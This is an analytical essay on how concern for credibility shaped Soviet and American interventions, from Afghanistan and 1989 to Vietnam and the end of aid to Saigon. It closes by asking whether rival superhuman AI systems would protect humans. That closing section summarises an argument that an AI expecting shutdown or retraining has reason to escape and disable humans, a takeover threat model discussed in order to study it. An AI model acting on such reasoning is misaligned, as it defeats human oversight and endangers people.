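Gorbachev wanted to end the war in Afghanistan from his first year in office, and in November 1986 he told the Politburo to finish it within two years. But he was not willing to leave at once. In February 1987, according to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, he said that the leadership could not just walk away and blame its predecessors. He said India and African governments would see this as a blow to Soviet authority, and people at home would ask why their soldiers had died.

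Johnson had worried about the same things in July 1965 and sent more troops. Gorbachev looked for a way to withdraw without appearing to flee. He replaced the Afghan leader, tried to strengthen the Afghan army and negotiated an international agreement, which the parties signed in Geneva in April 1988. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989, almost four years after Gorbachev took office. More than 3,000 Soviet soldiers died in Afghanistan from 1986 onwards.

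The historian Artemy Kalinovsky, in *A Long Goodbye* (2011), argues that fear for Soviet standing in the Third World did much to prolong the war in Afghanistan. Soviet officials also delayed withdrawal because they hoped that the Afghan government could learn to defend itself and that Washington would stop arming the rebels. Concern for reputation therefore prolonged the war by at most about three years, and probably less.

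The damage that Gorbachev feared is hard to find. India remained friendly and went on buying Soviet weapons. Several clients did change course or fall. Cuban troops began leaving Angola under an agreement of December 1988, Vietnam withdrew from Cambodia in 1989, Nicaragua's revolutionary government lost an election in 1990, and rebels overthrew the Ethiopian regime in 1991. But by then Moscow was urging its clients to settle their wars and cutting the aid they depended on, which explains these changes better than a loss of faith after the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. The Afghan government, which kept receiving Soviet supplies after the troops left, outlasted the Ethiopian one by almost a year.

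### Eastern Europe in 1989

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that every country should be free to choose its own system and that he would withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe. Eastern Europeans had heard Soviet promises before, and they remembered the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Poland was the first to find that Soviet troops would not intervene. Solidarity won a partly free election there in June 1989, and a non-communist became prime minister in August. In September Hungary, whose leaders had already agreed to free elections, let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands fled to the West. Huge crowds marched in Leipzig. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and Bulgaria's leader lost power the next day. Czechoslovakia's communists gave up their monopoly on power before the end of the month, and a firing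 squad shot Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, on Christmas Day.

Nobody knew at first how weak these governments had become without the Soviet army behind them, and each change gave people in the next country better information. Suppose a Czech dissident begins the year thinking there is a 50 percent chance that Gorbachev is willing to use force. Suppose also that he would crush any given defection 70 percent of the time if he is willing.

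| Defections that Moscow has let pass | Chance that Gorbachev is willing to use force |
|---|---|
| None | 50 percent |
| One | 23 percent |
| Two | 8 percent |
| Three | 3 percent |

By the third defection, joining a demonstration looks much safer. The shared weakness made the collapse possible, but news of the collapse also spread from country to country, which helps explain why the later changes came so fast.

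Khrushchev and Brezhnev were therefore partly right about reputation. By invading Hungary and Czechoslovakia, they convinced Eastern Europeans that Moscow would fight to keep control of their countries, and this belief helped hold the bloc together for decades. People elsewhere in the bloc could learn from these invasions because they had the same patron and faced the same question of whether it would use force against them. It doesn't follow that Poles would have learned much from a Soviet retreat in Angola.

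Shelest's fear also looks less foolish in hindsight, because the unrest did reach the Soviet Union. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, and in December 1991 more than 90 percent of Ukrainian voters voted for it too. Khrushchev's prediction that the West would go on the offensive was less accurate. A united Germany joined NATO in 1990, but no Western army attacked.

### Border states and distant clients

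Leaders in both Moscow and Washington feared that losing a small state would make them look weak to a rival, endanger neighboring countries and force them to explain the loss at home. They differed more in where they would fight. After 1945 the Soviet Union sent large ground forces into combat only in countries on its own border.

| State | Location | What Moscow did |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1956 | Soviet border | Invaded |
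| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Soviet border | Invaded |
| Afghanistan, 1979 | Soviet border | Invaded |
| Poland, 1980–81 | Soviet border | Pressed the Polish communists to impose martial law |
| Cuba, 1962 | Caribbean | Sent troops and missiles, then removed the missiles |
| Egypt, 1972 | Eastern Mediterranean | Brought its advisers home |
| Chile, 1973 | South America | Protested at the coup against a socialist president and broke off relations |
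| Somalia, 1977 | East Africa | Lost its base and backed Ethiopia instead |

Moscow showed this restraint partly because it lacked the means to fight a war in some places, such as Chile. But by the late 1970s it could fly large quantities of weapons to Angola and Ethiopia, and it still left most of the fighting there to Cubans and local armies. Soviet leaders seem to have valued distant clients enough to pay for them and take some risks, but not enough to send troops to fight for them, as they had done to keep Hungary.

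The United States also used force near home, as in the Dominican Republic in 1965, but its deadliest and most expensive Cold War campaigns were in Korea and Vietnam. American leaders had to justify those wars mostly by derived value, whereas Soviet leaders who cited credibility to justify intervening in Hungary or Afghanistan could also cite a shared border. Khrushchev could not make that argument about Cuba, and he agreed to remove his missiles within a week of Kennedy's public demand.

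## Whether leaders believed these arguments

Khrushchev told his colleagues in private that a retreat from Hungary would look weak, and Gorbachev expressed similar worries about Afghanistan thirty years later. Neither was speaking to voters. It is harder to tell whether American presidents meant what they said, because arguments about dominoes and credibility were useful for winning elections and getting money from Congress.

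*Dominoes and Bandwagons* (1991), a collection of essays edited by Robert Jervis and Jack Snyder, considers three explanations for why leaders made such arguments. Leaders may have been responding reasonably to uncertainty, since nobody could be sure that Thailand would survive. A psychological bias may have led them to see more danger than the evidence warranted. Or they may have been using a frightening argument to win a domestic fight over money, votes or office.

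| Explanation | What private records should contain |
|---|---|
| Reasonable response | The fears that leaders expressed in public, along with some idea of the odds and a comparison with the cost of acting |
| Psychological bias | The same fears, but with more confidence than the evidence allows, a few vivid precedents and little interest in contrary forecasts |
| Domestic tactic | Doubts that leaders hid from the public, and talk of elections, Congress and blame |

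When Acheson compared Greece to a rotten apple, he exaggerated for Congress, going further than he had in his own memorandum, but he seems to have believed the basic argument. In 1964, Johnson asked his officials whether the domino theory was true, which he would have had little reason to do if he had thought of it only as a way to win support.

### Munich and the fear of loss

Many leaders of Eisenhower's generation had learned from Munich that an aggressor who gets one small country will demand another, so fighting early does less harm than fighting later. On 4 April 1954, with a French garrison under siege at Dien Bien Phu in northern Vietnam, Eisenhower asked Winston Churchill, Britain's prime minister, to join a coalition to save Indochina. He reminded Churchill that their countries had failed to stop Hirohito, Mussolini and Hitler "by not acting in unity and in time", according to *Eisenhower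 for Our Time* (2024). Two days later, Dulles compared the situation to 1932, when Britain had refused to help the United States restrain Japan, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 192d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954).

Leaders have to learn from something, so reasoning from precedent becomes a bias only when they stop checking whether the cases match. Hitler had one of the world's strongest armies and planned to conquer his neighbours, while Ho Chi Minh was trying to drive a colonial power out of his own country. Vice President Nixon told the same meeting that the trouble in Indochina came from civil war, not outside aggression. Churchill had been the best-known British critic of the Munich agreement, yet he was unmoved by the comparison. He and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, did not share Eisenhower's belief in the domino theory and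 were more afraid that escalation would bring in China and start a world war.

Another possible bias is the fear of loss. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and they will take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

George Ball's dilemma of 1965 shows how this could matter. Suppose the United States loses 10 points of reputation if it leaves Vietnam, 20 if it fights and is defeated, and none if it wins, and that its chance of winning is 40 percent. Fighting then loses 12 points on average, so it is better to leave. But if the pain of a loss grows only with the square root of its size, leaving causes √10, or 3.2, units of pain, and fighting causes an average of 0.6 × √20, or 2.7, so the leader fights. He now needs only a 29 percent chance of winning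 to justify fighting, rather than 50 percent. If the same numbers were gains and he valued them by their square roots, he would take a certain 10 over a 60 percent chance of 20, although the gamble is worth 12 on average.

In *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk*, Taliaferro (2004) uses this theory to explain why great powers take such risks in the periphery. He argues that leaders intervene because they are averse to losing power, status or prestige. They often persist as losses mount, and even take risks with other great powers to keep a failing intervention going. His book *Balancing Risks* applies the argument to crises before the First World War, Japan's decisions in 1940 and 1941, and the Korean War. The Modern War Institute's *The Appeal of Covert Action* makes the related claim that leaders tolerate much more risk to save a friendly government than to overthrow a hostile one.

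The difficulty is knowing a leader's starting point. In 1965, Johnson could have seen South Vietnam as something the United States had and might lose, or as something it had mostly lost already. If a scholar decides which view he held only after seeing what he did, the theory can fit almost any decision.

### Presidents who care about looking resolute

Fear of loss is supposed to affect nearly everyone, but Keren Yarhi-Milo argues in *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018) that leaders differ in how much they care about appearing resolute. She distinguishes them by what psychologists call self-monitoring, people's tendency to adjust their behaviour to manage how others see them. High self-monitors care more about status and believe they can shape their image, so she expects them to be more willing to fight for a reputation.

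She could not give presidents a personality test, so she asked 68 presidential historians to answer the standard questionnaire for them. She asked them to describe each man as he was before he first won the presidency, and avoided hinting that the study was about the use of force. She measured each president's faith in military force separately, by analysing his foreign policy speeches. According to *Fighting for face* (Haslam, 2019), Kennedy, Johnson, Reagan and Clinton scored especially high on self-monitoring among the eleven presidents from Truman to George W. Bush. Carter, Ford and the elder Bush scored relatively low.

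High self-monitors started nearly twice as many militarized disputes as low self-monitors, even after she controlled for other influences at home and abroad. Personality should not have made this much difference if concern for reputation were only a response to circumstances. But that concern may not be a bias, since Haslam notes that disputes under high self-monitors were also more likely to end well for the United States, perhaps because these presidents judged their rivals better or picked easier fights.

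Eleven presidents are a small sample, and historians may remember the younger Johnson differently because they know he escalated in Vietnam. In a symposium on the book (Colgan, Martínez Machain and colleagues 2019, *Roundtable XI-10*), Michael Poznansky observed that the book's count of disputes does not separate vital issues from minor ones, although the theory is mainly about fighting over minor ones. Kenneth Schultz pointed out that Johnson's Southern background, his limited combat experience or his belief that most threats come from outside aggression could also explain his escalation.

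Personality may also affect how long wars last. Harden (2021) found that between 1897 and 2008, presidents who were more narcissistic prolonged wars because they wanted an ending that looked like a win.

### Coalitions, votes and the loss of China

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Snyder traces exaggerated fears to coalitions of groups that profit from expansion. No single group is strong enough to get its way, so they trade support. Before 1914, for example, German landowners wanted tariffs on Russian grain, while the navy and heavy industry wanted a fleet to rival Britain's. Both got what they wanted, and Germany antagonised both Russia and Britain. The coalition needs a story about national security to justify such a bargain to everyone else. Wikisum's *Snyder*, a set of student notes on the book, lists the usual stories: that one loss will lead to many, that whoever strikes first has a large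 advantage, and that threats will make enemies back down and other states join the winner.

Snyder thinks these stories eventually outlast the coalitions that first promoted them. Politicians who inherit a story may sincerely believe it, which makes it harder to tell from private records whether it began as a tactic. Snyder also expects the problem to be milder in democracies, where narrow interests usually have less power.

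Narrow interests in the United States could use the domino theory to support their own causes. In April 1954 Lyndon Johnson, then a senator from Texas, asked the Senate to keep a tin smelter in Texas City open for another year. At Eisenhower's news conference on 29 April, a reporter told him that Johnson had cited the danger to Indochina, whose fall would cut the free world off from Indonesian tin. Johnson may have believed this argument, which also served Texas City's interests. But nobody has shown that such interests were strong enough to cause the war in Vietnam.

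Voters are a more plausible source of pressure. Friedman argues in *Issue Image Tradeoffs* (2022) that presidential candidates take more hawkish positions than voters want because these positions make them look like strong leaders. His evidence includes three decades of survey data on defence spending. A president might therefore fear looking weak over a country that most voters did not want to fight for.

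Johnson had seen this happen to Truman. After the communists won in China in 1949, Republicans accused Truman's administration of losing the country, which helped Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against supposed communists in government. Johnson later told his biographer Doris Kearns that Truman and Acheson had lost their effectiveness from the day the communists took over, and that the uproar over China was trivial compared with what would follow the loss of Vietnam. He said this after the war had ruined his presidency, when he had a strong motive to describe himself as trapped.

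Recordings of Johnson's telephone calls are better evidence. On 27 May 1964 he told McGeorge Bundy that he didn't think Vietnam was worth fighting for and didn't think the United States could get out. The same day he suggested to Senator Richard Russell that Congress would impeach a president who withdrew. The tactical explanation predicts this private doubt and fear of blame. But Johnson also told Bundy that if you start running from the communists, they may chase you into your own kitchen. He seems to have feared both communist expansion and Republican attacks over a withdrawal.

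In February 1965 Vice President Hubert Humphrey advised Johnson that, after his landslide victory in November, this was the least risky year politically to cut his losses in Vietnam. Johnson escalated anyway, but fear of blame may still have influenced him, since he was trying to get Medicare and the Voting Rights Act through Congress that year and did not want a fight over who had lost Vietnam.

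### Eisenhower and Dien Bien Phu

Spring 1954 is a good test of all three explanations because Eisenhower, who made the domino theory famous, declined to fight for Indochina, the first domino in the theory. On 7 April he called the possible consequences of losing Indochina "incalculable", but he had already turned down a French request for American air strikes to save Dien Bien Phu. Miller Center's *America's Vietnam* attributes his public warning to a wish not to appear indifferent to the communist threat in Asia.

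But Eisenhower had made the same prediction in his diary, where he had nobody to persuade. In March 1951, as NATO's commander in Europe, he wrote that if the French quit, Southeast Asia and Indonesia could easily fall, followed by India. *Eisenhower for Our Time* quotes this entry, in which he also wrote that no military victory was possible in that kind of theatre. He therefore had both the fear and the reason for staying out three years before he had to decide whether to intervene. In August 1953 he also used the fear to persuade state governors that $400 million in aid for the French war was money well spent.

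According to the minutes of the National Security Council meeting on 6 April 1954, Eisenhower said that there was "no possibility whatever" of the United States intervening alone. He also rejected the idea that losing Indochina would necessarily mean losing the rest of Southeast Asia. Later in the meeting, the treasury secretary, George Humphrey, worried that Washington was undertaking to prevent communist governments everywhere. Eisenhower replied that Indochina was the first in a row of dominoes, and that if it fell, its neighbours would shortly follow. These statements are easier to reconcile if he saw the chain reaction as a serious danger that the United States could reduce by strengthening the neighbours, rather than as a certainty.

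Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty, recorded in *Hagerty Diary, April 1, 1954* that the president told two newspaper executives over lunch that he might have to send planes from two aircraft carriers to bomb the forces around Dien Bien Phu. If he did, "we'd have to deny it forever". A strike that Washington denied would have done little to reassure allies about American resolve, although the Chinese would probably have guessed whose planes they were. Eisenhower was thinking mainly about saving the French position.

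Domestic politics pushed Eisenhower away from war. On 26 April Charles Halleck, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, complained that talk of sending American boys to Indochina "had really hurt". Eisenhower answered that the United States must not show weakness or let the Russians think it might not resist, according to a note by Nixon in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. If he had been talking about resistance only to please his party, Halleck's complaint would have given him a reason to stop. He added that it was unwise to tell the Russians everything the United States would or would not do, which suggests that his public warnings were partly a bluff aimed at Moscow.

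The council discussed intervention again on 29 April. Harold Stassen, who ran the foreign aid programme, wanted the United States to send ground troops, alone if necessary. Eisenhower replied that he could not imagine a ground war in Indochina that the American people would support and that would not unbalance the country's defences. In his memoirs, quoted in another State Department note, he recalled warning that a series of Asian wars would drain American resources and might force an attack on China itself. He also expected China to move against South Korea if the United States fought alone in Indochina, according to the State Department. *Hagerty Diary, April 29, 1954* records that Eisenhower had said earlier that day that the French had made Dien Bien Phu a symbol and were trying to hold it "against impossible odds". The council put off any military action until it saw how the Geneva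 conference was going.

That morning Eisenhower had told reporters that he was steering between an unattainable outcome and an unacceptable one, and he had declined to endorse partition. Dien Bien Phu fell on 7 May, and in July the Geneva agreement gave the communists the northern half of Vietnam. The United States did not sign the agreement but promised not to use force to upset it. Eisenhower could accept the settlement but did not want to be responsible for it. *Hagerty Diary, Thursday, July 8, 1954* records that he had worried the French would try to get American approval of the terms if Dulles or his deputy attended the talks.

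On the whole, Eisenhower's conduct looks more like a reasonable response to uncertainty than any of the alternatives. He took the danger seriously but judged that a war without allies would be worse. Taliaferro's argument fits this case less well, because Eisenhower faced a large loss and refused the gamble that might have averted it.

### What Eisenhower did instead

Eisenhower's restraint does not prove that he disbelieved his own warning. Historians disagree about whether he set conditions for intervention to avoid it or would have fought if allies and Congress had agreed. *Eisenhower for Our Time* argues that he would have fought with that support, citing how hard his administration worked to meet the conditions, which included British participation and a French promise of full independence for Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Britain refused to join before Geneva, and Australia and New Zealand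 later declined too. In this interpretation, Britain deserves some of the credit for American restraint.

Eisenhower also tried to limit the loss. On 6 April he had warmly approved of an alliance to defend Southeast Asia even if Indochina fell, and on 5 May he told reporters that it was being planned, according to the State Department. SEATO followed in September. He also gave money and military support to Ngo Dinh Diem's government in South Vietnam, and his administration helped it avoid the 1956 election that was supposed to reunite the country. Someone who believed in the domino theory could sensibly have given up the first domino and reinforced the next.

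This choice made the next retreat harder. In 1954 the defeat was mainly France's, and Eisenhower could fall back to a new line within Vietnam. By 1965 the United States had spent a decade promising to hold that line. Even if Johnson shared Eisenhower's beliefs about dominoes, he had more reason to fear withdrawing.

### Why a mistake can explain a war and a pretext cannot

If Johnson believed that losing South Vietnam would bring down Thailand, that belief could have led him to fight even if it was wrong. Thailand's survival after 1975 helps us judge whether he was right, but not why he acted in 1965. If he used the domino theory only as a pretext, he would have fought without it, for a reason he concealed, such as fear of blame. The pretext could still help explain how he was able to fight, because members of Congress who believed it may have voted to fund the war.

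The available records suggest that American leaders really did fear that Vietnam's neighbours would fall. *Pentagon Papers Part II*, which government researchers wrote in secret, places the domino principle "at the root of U.S. policy". The researchers had no voters to persuade, though they relied on papers that officials had written to persuade one another. By 1965, however, McNaughton privately gave American reputation much more weight than the neighbouring states, so convincing Johnson that Thailand was safe might not have been enough to make him withdraw. Johnson would also have needed to believe that the allies would forgive a withdrawal and that he could survive being the president who lost Vietnam.

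## What reputational value did for the small states

The American fear of a humiliating defeat greatly benefited the government in Saigon. In 1964 the communists were close to winning, and without American troops South Vietnam would probably have fallen within a year or two. With them it survived until April 1975, though its people suffered terribly.

### Money, soldiers and leverage

From 1953 to 1975 the United States gave South Vietnam $28.5 billion in military and economic aid, in addition to what it spent on its own forces there, according to *The Human Cost of War*, a compilation of statistics. The aid supported an army, navy, air force and militia that grew from about 511,000 people at the end of 1964 to nearly 1.1 million at the end of 1972, according to Nguyen and Preston (2024), in *The War in Numbers*. These totals included "ghost" soldiers, whom commanders kept on their rosters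 so they could pocket the pay. General William Westmoreland, who commanded the American forces until 1968, thought ghosts might make up 10 percent of the total, and the American adviser John Paul Vann thought 20 percent. Those estimates would mean that between 109,000 and 218,000 of the soldiers listed in 1972 did not exist.

Washington found it hard to stop this kind of abuse, because carrying out its most obvious threat, to cut off aid or leave, would have brought on the defeat it was fighting to avoid. Suppose a patron would gain 2 points from a reform but lose 10 in reputation by abandoning the client. The client can safely refuse the reform, because the patron would lose far more by carrying out its threat than by giving way. Weakness can also help the client bargain, because a patron is more likely to believe that a weak government will collapse if pushed too hard.

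*The USA in Vietnam* (Elias 2020) identifies 105 American policy requests to Saigon between 1964 and 1973. Elias's book *Why Allies Rebel* (Elias 2020) compares nine wars in which a foreign army helped a local government fight insurgents. It finds that the local governments met about a third of their patrons' requests, partly met another third and ignored the rest. She argues that they could refuse requests because a foreign army fighting insurgents needs a working local government and cannot supply one itself. Saigon became much more cooperative after the Tet Offensive of 1968, when communist forces attacked cities across the South. Because the patrons' advice was not always good, defying it sometimes did no harm.

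In her dissertation, *The Critical Ally*, Elias argues that clients are likely to shirk when both allies want something done and the patron can do it alone. American officials often complained that the South Vietnamese army left the fighting to them, though more South Vietnamese than American soldiers died in combat every year from 1965 to 1972.

### Thieu rejects the peace agreement

Saigon's most important act of defiance came in October 1972, when Kissinger and the North Vietnamese negotiator Le Duc Tho agreed on a draft peace treaty in Paris. Hanoi had dropped its demand that South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, leave office. But the draft let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, and the Office of the Historian's *Breakdown of Negotiations, November 1972–December 1972* puts their number at 140,000 to 300,000. Thieu first learned of the draft from captured enemy documents,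 according to *Nixon's War* (Nguyen and Asselin, 2025).

South Vietnamese President Thieu refused to accept the draft peace proposal. Kissinger cabled Nixon that Thieu's terms "verge on insanity", according to *South Vietnamese President Thieu turns down peace proposal* (HISTORY.com Editors 2009). Less than a week before the American presidential election, NZPA-Reuter's *Thieu declares* reported that Thieu had called the draft "a sell-out, and a surrender" on the radio.

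Nixon could have signed the peace agreement without South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu. Instead he sent Kissinger back to Paris in November to seek 69 changes that Saigon wanted, which Kissinger considered a major error. Hanoi responded by reopening points it had already settled, as Carland and Keefer record in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume IX, Vietnam*. The talks broke down in December. Nixon then bombed North Vietnam on eleven days, dropping about 20,000 tons, partly to show Saigon that he would enforce an agreement.

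Thieu had delayed peace between the United States and North Vietnam by three months but gained little else. The agreement signed on 27 January 1973 closely resembled the October draft and left North Vietnamese troops in the South. Thieu gave in after Nixon threatened that month to sign without him. The threat was more believable than it would have been in October, because Nixon had now visibly tried to meet Thieu's objections and a more hostile Congress was about to take up the war.

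### What the war did to the population

The United States needed South Vietnam's government to survive, but this need did not extend to the welfare or even the survival of its people. In 1965 McNaughton had given their welfare a weight of only 10 percent among American aims. American aircraft dropped about 3.2 million tons of munitions on South Vietnam, their ally, and 880,000 tons on North Vietnam. The South received more than the United States and Britain together had dropped in the European theatre of the Second World War. The targets were communist forces, who were often among civilians.

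Both sides killed civilians. Tufts University's *Vietnam* cites an estimate that the Viet Cong assassinated 36,725 people, usually choosing them individually, while American and South Vietnamese bombing killed indiscriminately.

*Vietnamese Casualties During the American War* (Hirschman, Preston and Vu 1995) used a 1991 survey of 403 households, in two places in the North and two in the South, to estimate the total number of deaths. Interviewers asked people when their parents and siblings had died and whether the war had killed them. The researchers converted the answers into death rates and applied these to the whole population.

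| Group | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| South Vietnamese soldiers killed in combat, 1965–72 | 171,331 |
| South Vietnamese civilians, 1965–74 | 195,000 to 430,000 |
| All Vietnamese war deaths, North and South, 1965–75 | 791,000 to 1,141,000 |

The survey total of about one million is much lower than the Vietnamese government's 3.1 million, which covers the years from 1954. The survey used a small sample, with only 71 war deaths that respondents could date to 1965–75, and it missed families in which nobody survived. Even so, the figures for the South alone are 2 to 3.5 percent of its roughly 17 million people.

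Starting in 1969, Nixon reduced American losses by withdrawing troops and telling commanders to be less aggressive on the ground. American combat deaths fell from 9,414 that year to 300 in 1972, while South Vietnamese combat deaths rose from 21,833 to 39,587. American voters could reasonably have thought the war was winding down.

American commanders measured success in ways that gave them little reason to protect civilians. A main measure was the "body count" of enemy dead, to which some officers added civilians. The Hamlet Evaluation System, begun in 1967, was better because it rated hamlets on health care, education and economic opportunity as well as security. By January 1970 about four-fifths of hamlets were in its top three categories, but fewer than 4 percent were in the highest, because the policy was to gain superficial control of as many places as possible. The figures could also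 improve while people suffered. Bombing and shelling drove almost everyone out of some communist areas, and refugees who reached government territory then counted as under government control.

### The dispute over a "decent interval"

Some historians argue that by 1971 or 1972 Nixon and Kissinger had given up on saving South Vietnam. On this account, they wanted only a "decent interval" between the American withdrawal and Saigon's fall, long enough to protect American credibility and their own reputations.

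Kissinger wrote "We want a decent interval" in the margin of his briefing book for a secret trip to Beijing in July 1971, according to History News Network's *Nixon's "Decent Interval" Vietnam Strategy Should Give Obama Pause on Afghanistan*. On the trip, he told Zhou Enlai that the United States wanted a ceasefire of about eighteen months and would not intervene if Saigon's government fell after the Americans had left. In a recording of 3 August 1972, published in Miller Center's *Nixon, Kissinger, and the 'Decent Interval'*, he told Nixon that they needed a formula to hold things together for a year or two. If they settled that October, he said, "by January '74 no one will give a damn". Nixon said the same day that South Vietnam could probably never survive anyway.

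Jeffrey Kimball, the historian who found the note in the briefing book, argues in an essay for History News Network that the two men had adopted this solution by 1971. In a 2014 H-Diplo/ISSF forum, Bronwyn Lewis also concludes that most of the evidence supports it.

Larry Berman disagrees, and thinks Nixon meant to keep using American air power to preserve South Vietnam. Pierre Asselin argues that a president who wanted only an interval would have ignored Thieu's refusal and signed with Hanoi, rather than send Kissinger back with 69 changes. John Carland, who co-edited the State Department's volume on the negotiations, found no written plan for such a strategy. Luke Nichter, who has studied the White House tapes, thinks the theory fits the conversations after Nixon's visit to China in February 1972 much better than the earlier ones.

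Asselin's argument is less decisive than it seems, because even a president who expected Saigon to fall had reason to want Thieu's signature. A public break with Thieu would have made the agreement look like a betrayal. Kissinger may have been telling Zhou what Zhou wanted to hear, but this cannot explain Kissinger's private remarks to Nixon. The evidence best fits Johannes Kadura's interpretation that Nixon and Kissinger hoped to preserve South Vietnam and had a second plan to protect Washington from blame if they failed.

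Nixon's later conduct does not settle the matter. Both sides broke the ceasefire almost at once, and he never bombed North Vietnam again, although the law allowed it until mid-August 1973. But Watergate was by then destroying his presidency, so he may have wanted to act but felt unable to.

Even if Nixon was sincere, Saigon's leverage over the United States weakened with time. Suppose the United States would lose 10 points of reputation if South Vietnam fell on the day the troops left, and that this loss halves every six months afterward as people lose interest. Suppose also that South Vietnam is worth 1 point in itself and that rescuing it requires a sacrifice worth 3. The United States should then rescue it during about the first fourteen months and refuse after that. Thieu's government fell 27 months after the Paris agreement, well past that point.

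### The end of American aid

Nixon had secretly promised Thieu "severe retaliation" if Hanoi broke the ceasefire, according to History News Network's *What Happened When Democrats in Congress Cut Off Funding*. The secrecy weakened the promise, because few people would know if an American president broke it. In June 1973 Congress voted to ban spending on American combat in Indochina from 15 August.

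Melvin Laird, Nixon's first defense secretary, thought it was a mistake to suggest that peace had arrived, because this would make further aid harder to justify, according to the OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*. For the fiscal year beginning in July 1974, the administration asked for $1.45 billion in military aid. Congress authorized $1 billion but provided only $700 million. History News Network's *The Myth That Congress Cut Off Funding for South Vietnam* rightly points out that Congress reduced aid rather than ending it. But $700 million was less than the United States had spent on the war every nine days at its 1968 rate.

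About 30,000 South Vietnamese soldiers died in 1974, according to a U.S. Senate report, more than in any year when American troops were fighting except 1972. The smaller aid budget and Nixon's resignation that August encouraged Hanoi to attempt a full conquest. According to the OSD Historical Office, Pentagon analysts did not expect South Vietnam to be decisively defeated in the 1975 dry season.

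Early in 1975, President Gerald Ford asked for another $300 million, which a document in the Ford Library (1975) compares to about four days of spending in 1968. In April, with the South Vietnamese army collapsing, he asked for $722 million in military aid and $250 million in economic and humanitarian aid. *Emergency Military Assistance and Economic and Humanitarian Aid to South Vietnam, 1975* (Senate Committee on Appropriations, 1975) covers this request. Congress refused the military aid, according to Salem Press. The weapons could hardly have arrived in time to matter. Communist forces took Saigon on 30 April. About 130,000 refugees went to the United States that year, and the new government sent hundreds of thousands of former soldiers and officials to prison camps.

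### When reputation protects a weak party

South Vietnam's experience suggests four conditions under which reputational value protects a weak party.

A small state's reputational value depends partly on whether its patron has publicly committed to defend it, because a retreat reveals less about a patron that never promised to fight. Several presidents had publicly promised to defend South Vietnam, but Nixon made his most specific promise of retaliation in secret.

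Rivals, allies and voters must also be paying attention when the danger comes. If they aren't, the patron can break its promise with few consequences. Kissinger was counting on this when he predicted that nobody would care by January 1974.

The patron must have no way to impress that audience with fewer resources. If a rescue takes 5 units of resources and a successful summit takes 2 but improves the patron's standing just as much, a patron that cares only about its standing will hold the summit. Nixon's opening to China raised American standing without a battle. Nguyen and Asselin point out that it also removed one of the main reasons for the Vietnam War, which was to contain China.

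These conditions give a patron reason to keep a government in power, but the patron could do that by destroying much of the country. It has reason to protect the people as well only if it counts their welfare as part of success, either because it cares about their welfare or because its audience does. Many American protesters cared about Vietnamese deaths, but they mostly wanted their country to leave Vietnam, so their concern did not give Washington a reason to stay and protect people better.

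| Condition | 1965–68 | 1969–72 | 1973–April 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public commitment | Held | Held, but weakened as troops left | Mostly failed after Congress banned combat |
| Watching audience | Held | Held | Faded once American troops and prisoners were home |
| No cheaper way to impress it | Held, in the view of most officials | Failed after the opening to China | Failed |
| Success includes the people's welfare | Barely held | Held in part, through the hamlet ratings | Failed |

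Even if all four conditions hold, the patron may not be strong enough to win. A firm commitment to the government also does not make its people safer. Washington was most committed to Saigon between 1965 and 1968, and in those years the tonnage American aircraft dropped on South Vietnam annually rose from about 118,000 to 794,000.

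## Whether rival AI systems would have similar reasons to protect humans

American concern for credibility helped the government in Saigon survive for about ten years, though it did much less for the people living under it. Some writers on artificial intelligence hope that similar self-interest could one day protect humans. Suppose that several AI systems become far stronger than humans and that none of them dominates the others. Humans would then resemble a peripheral state, too weak to defend themselves and too unimportant to shift the balance between the AIs. If the AIs cared about people for their own sake, people might be safe anyway. The case is harder if the AIs are indifferent, because humans would then be protected only if harming them would damage the AIs' own interests.

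### What humans could offer in trade

The law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI indifferent to humans might still find them useful. Salib discusses the paper with Daniel Filan in *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of Filan's podcast on AI risk. The paper starts from the fact that an AI is legally its owner's property. An AI with its own goals can expect its owner to switch it off or retrain it, so it has a reason to escape and to disable humans before they can stop it. Humans who expect this have a reason to strike first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, even though both would do better if neither attacked.

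Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. A contract between humans and AIs not to exterminate each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce an ordinary contract, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment. Each trade would leave both sides better off and let them expect more trades, which a war would end.

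Filan doubted that humans would have anything to sell for long. Salib answered with the principle of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who bills $2,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $1,000 in billable work. She saves $700 by paying a tax preparer $300, even though the preparer needs a full hour. An AI that is better than humans at everything could hire them for the same reason. But Salib accepts that the wages might not be enough to live on, and that explaining a task to a human could be more work for an AI than doing it. He also accepts that if both sides can foresee when trade will stop being worthwhile, they have a reason to fight now. And he assumes that the AIs still have something to fear from a war with humans.

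A useful trading partner has intrinsic value, like a client state with oil or harbours. Once humans have nothing left to sell, their safety depends on derived value, which here means how harming them would affect relations among the AIs.

### Alaska and the fear of being next

The economist Robin Hanson described one such effect in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care mostly about whether the locals obey the law and respect property. Hanson thought humans could live comfortably on their savings if the robots kept the peace with humans using the same law they used among themselves.

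In *The case for AI property rights* (January 2026), Guive Assadi explains why robots might use one law for both themselves and humans. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because every other owner would then worry about being next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, and the whole economy suffers.

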